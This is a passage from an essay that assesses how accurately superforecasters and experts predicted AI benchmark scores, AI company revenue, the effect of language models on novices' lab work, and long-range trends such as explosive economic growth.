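The forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some were easier than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the starting score to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Still, people who expected very fast change did well on this kind of question. The 2022 participants' forecasts on their own questions were much too low, though they were looking further ahead and made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

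Even the enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure from August 2024. By December the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple. Even tripling the December figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

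Revenue is closer to economic growth than test scores are, because it measures what customers will pay. But $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of American GDP, so the companies' revenue could double several times before it had much direct effect on the national growth rate.

### A laboratory trial that disappointed most forecasters

Language models were less useful in the laboratory than most people expected. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the results with forecasts by 30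 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all experts | 20% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial detected no benefit from the models. Superforecasters came closest to the actual figures, mainly because they better estimated how often beginners fail. But both they and the experts as a whole expected the models to double the success rate, so the superforecasters were proportionally just as wrong about the effect of AI.

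The virologists, who know laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the first attempts are. But the samples were small, and Parry and colleagues found that the gap between superforecasters and experts could be due to chance. The groups still ranked in the same order in more than three-quarters of the researchers' random resamplings of the data.

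Other evidence from the same year points the opposite way. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. That rating depends on whether a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training, while the trial counted how many novices finished the work. The trial also used models from mid-2025. A model may give good answers about biology while the person using it still contaminates the cells. A forecaster who judged AI by test results would have expected more from the trial than one who thought about the practical difficulties of lab work.

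### How long the skill lasts and how far ahead it reaches

Superforecasters were still more accurate than the public in 2024, nine years after the ACE tournament ended. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that on ForecastBench's questions, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096 in the simple form, compared with 0.121 for the public. Some superforecasters joined later through Good Judgment Open, so this is not a clean test of whether the same people kept their skill, but the selection method evidently still identified good forecasters.

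Another 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites the result. Three hundred days is a long lead for an election or a central bank decision, but short compared with the 28 years between the 2022 tournament and 2050.

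Some of what made superforecasters accurate may not carry over to AI. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's researchers, who found that the best forecasters were more intelligent and more open-minded, thought for longer and updated more often. These habits should help with any subject. But they also knew more about politics, and the tournament was mostly about politics. Good Judgment praises superforecasters for staying calm when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 and futures markets wrongly predicted that American interest rates would stop rising. The same resistance to dramatic news may have made them less accurate about AI in 2022, when the dramatic news was right.

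Long-range forecasts are hard to study because researchers have few they can score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* collected examples from past decades. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4% above the real figure of about 6.1 billion. The forecaster gave no range, so we can't tell whether the error was within the uncertainty they expected. Another account of the same research, *how feasible is long range forecasting*, explains that many of the old forecasts were also too vague to judge, or impossible to check.

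*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. It scores forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Participants estimated which countries would become declared nuclear powers and which national borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, but not so slowly that anyone could predict them.

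In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, and it fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. The generalists were experts in other fields, not superforecasters, a category that did not exist yet. The researchers warn that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and participants had little time. The specialists' lead also depends on how history turned out, since it would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

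A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and producing either usually takes years, so specialists can watch the preparations. AI capability also depends on measurable inputs, such as chips and spending, which may give specialists a similar advantage. How the whole economy responds to AI depends on many more decisions by many more people, and in that respect it is more like border changes. This analogy draws on only two subjects, but if it holds, AI experts may forecast test scores better than superforecasters do and have no advantage in forecasting growth.

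### What wrong benchmark forecasts imply about acceleration

Forecasters can badly underestimate a test score even when AI is not accelerating. A score cannot exceed 100%, so it usually follows an S-shaped curve. One way to describe the curve is through the odds of a correct answer:

odds = s / (1 − s)

where s is the share of problems solved. Suppose that the odds rise ninefold every year, a constant rate. The score would then go from 1.2% to 10%, 50%, 90% and 98.8% in successive years. A forecaster who saw the rise from 1.2% to 10% and expected another nine points would predict 19%, and the true score would be 50%. The forecast would be wrong by 31 points although nothing had sped up.

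If AI is further along than superforecasters thought, it will probably be able to do AI research sooner than they expected. This matters for the acceleration pilot, where the two groups' forecasts came within three points of each other once they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. It is much weaker evidence of how fast AI would progress or the economy would grow afterwards.

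The order in which questions are settled also favours people who expect fast change. The olympiad question has an answer because AI reached the gold standard early. If it hadn't, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would not yet have got credit for their doubts. Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this bias, so the three benchmark results are fairer evidence than the olympiad. Forecasts of fast change can also be proved wrong early if their dates are near, as the AI Digest respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern were within a year.

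For the forecasts of extreme growth, the bias is almost total. A person who says that world growth will not pass 15% by 2100 could be wrong next year, but a person who says that it will cannot be wrong until 2100. Ordinary years do count slightly in favour of the first person. If an event has the same chance f every year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' 2.75% is about 0.036% a year, and the experts' 19% is about 0.27%. At those rates, the superforecasters would have given explosive growth a 0.14% chance of happening in the first four years, and the experts 1.1%. Four years without it favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.01. The real factor is probably even closer to 1, because most people who expect explosive growth expect it later in the century.

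Researchers have found little sign that people with better short-range accuracy hold different long-range views, so that accuracy may not help much in choosing between those views. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This is a fairly weak test for AI, because most of the questions were on other subjects. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median 0.18% chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and both groups' estimates ranged widely. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

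One reason is that people who agree about test scores can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's review gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who expected AGI in about 2031, and the economist Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how closely test scores track progress towards machines that can replace workers. RE-Bench, for instance, sets well-defined problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

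Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the same difficulty for long-term dangers, where feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the people who do best. These tournaments would identify good forecasters of AI progress sooner, but would not show whether they also forecast growth well.

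The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Some cover labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services, which are more closely related to automation and growth than any test score is. Another is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The institute's review gives the superforecasters' probability as 1% and the experts' as 9%, although Hadshar's earlier account gave 3% for the experts. With the review's figures, a yes would favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1.
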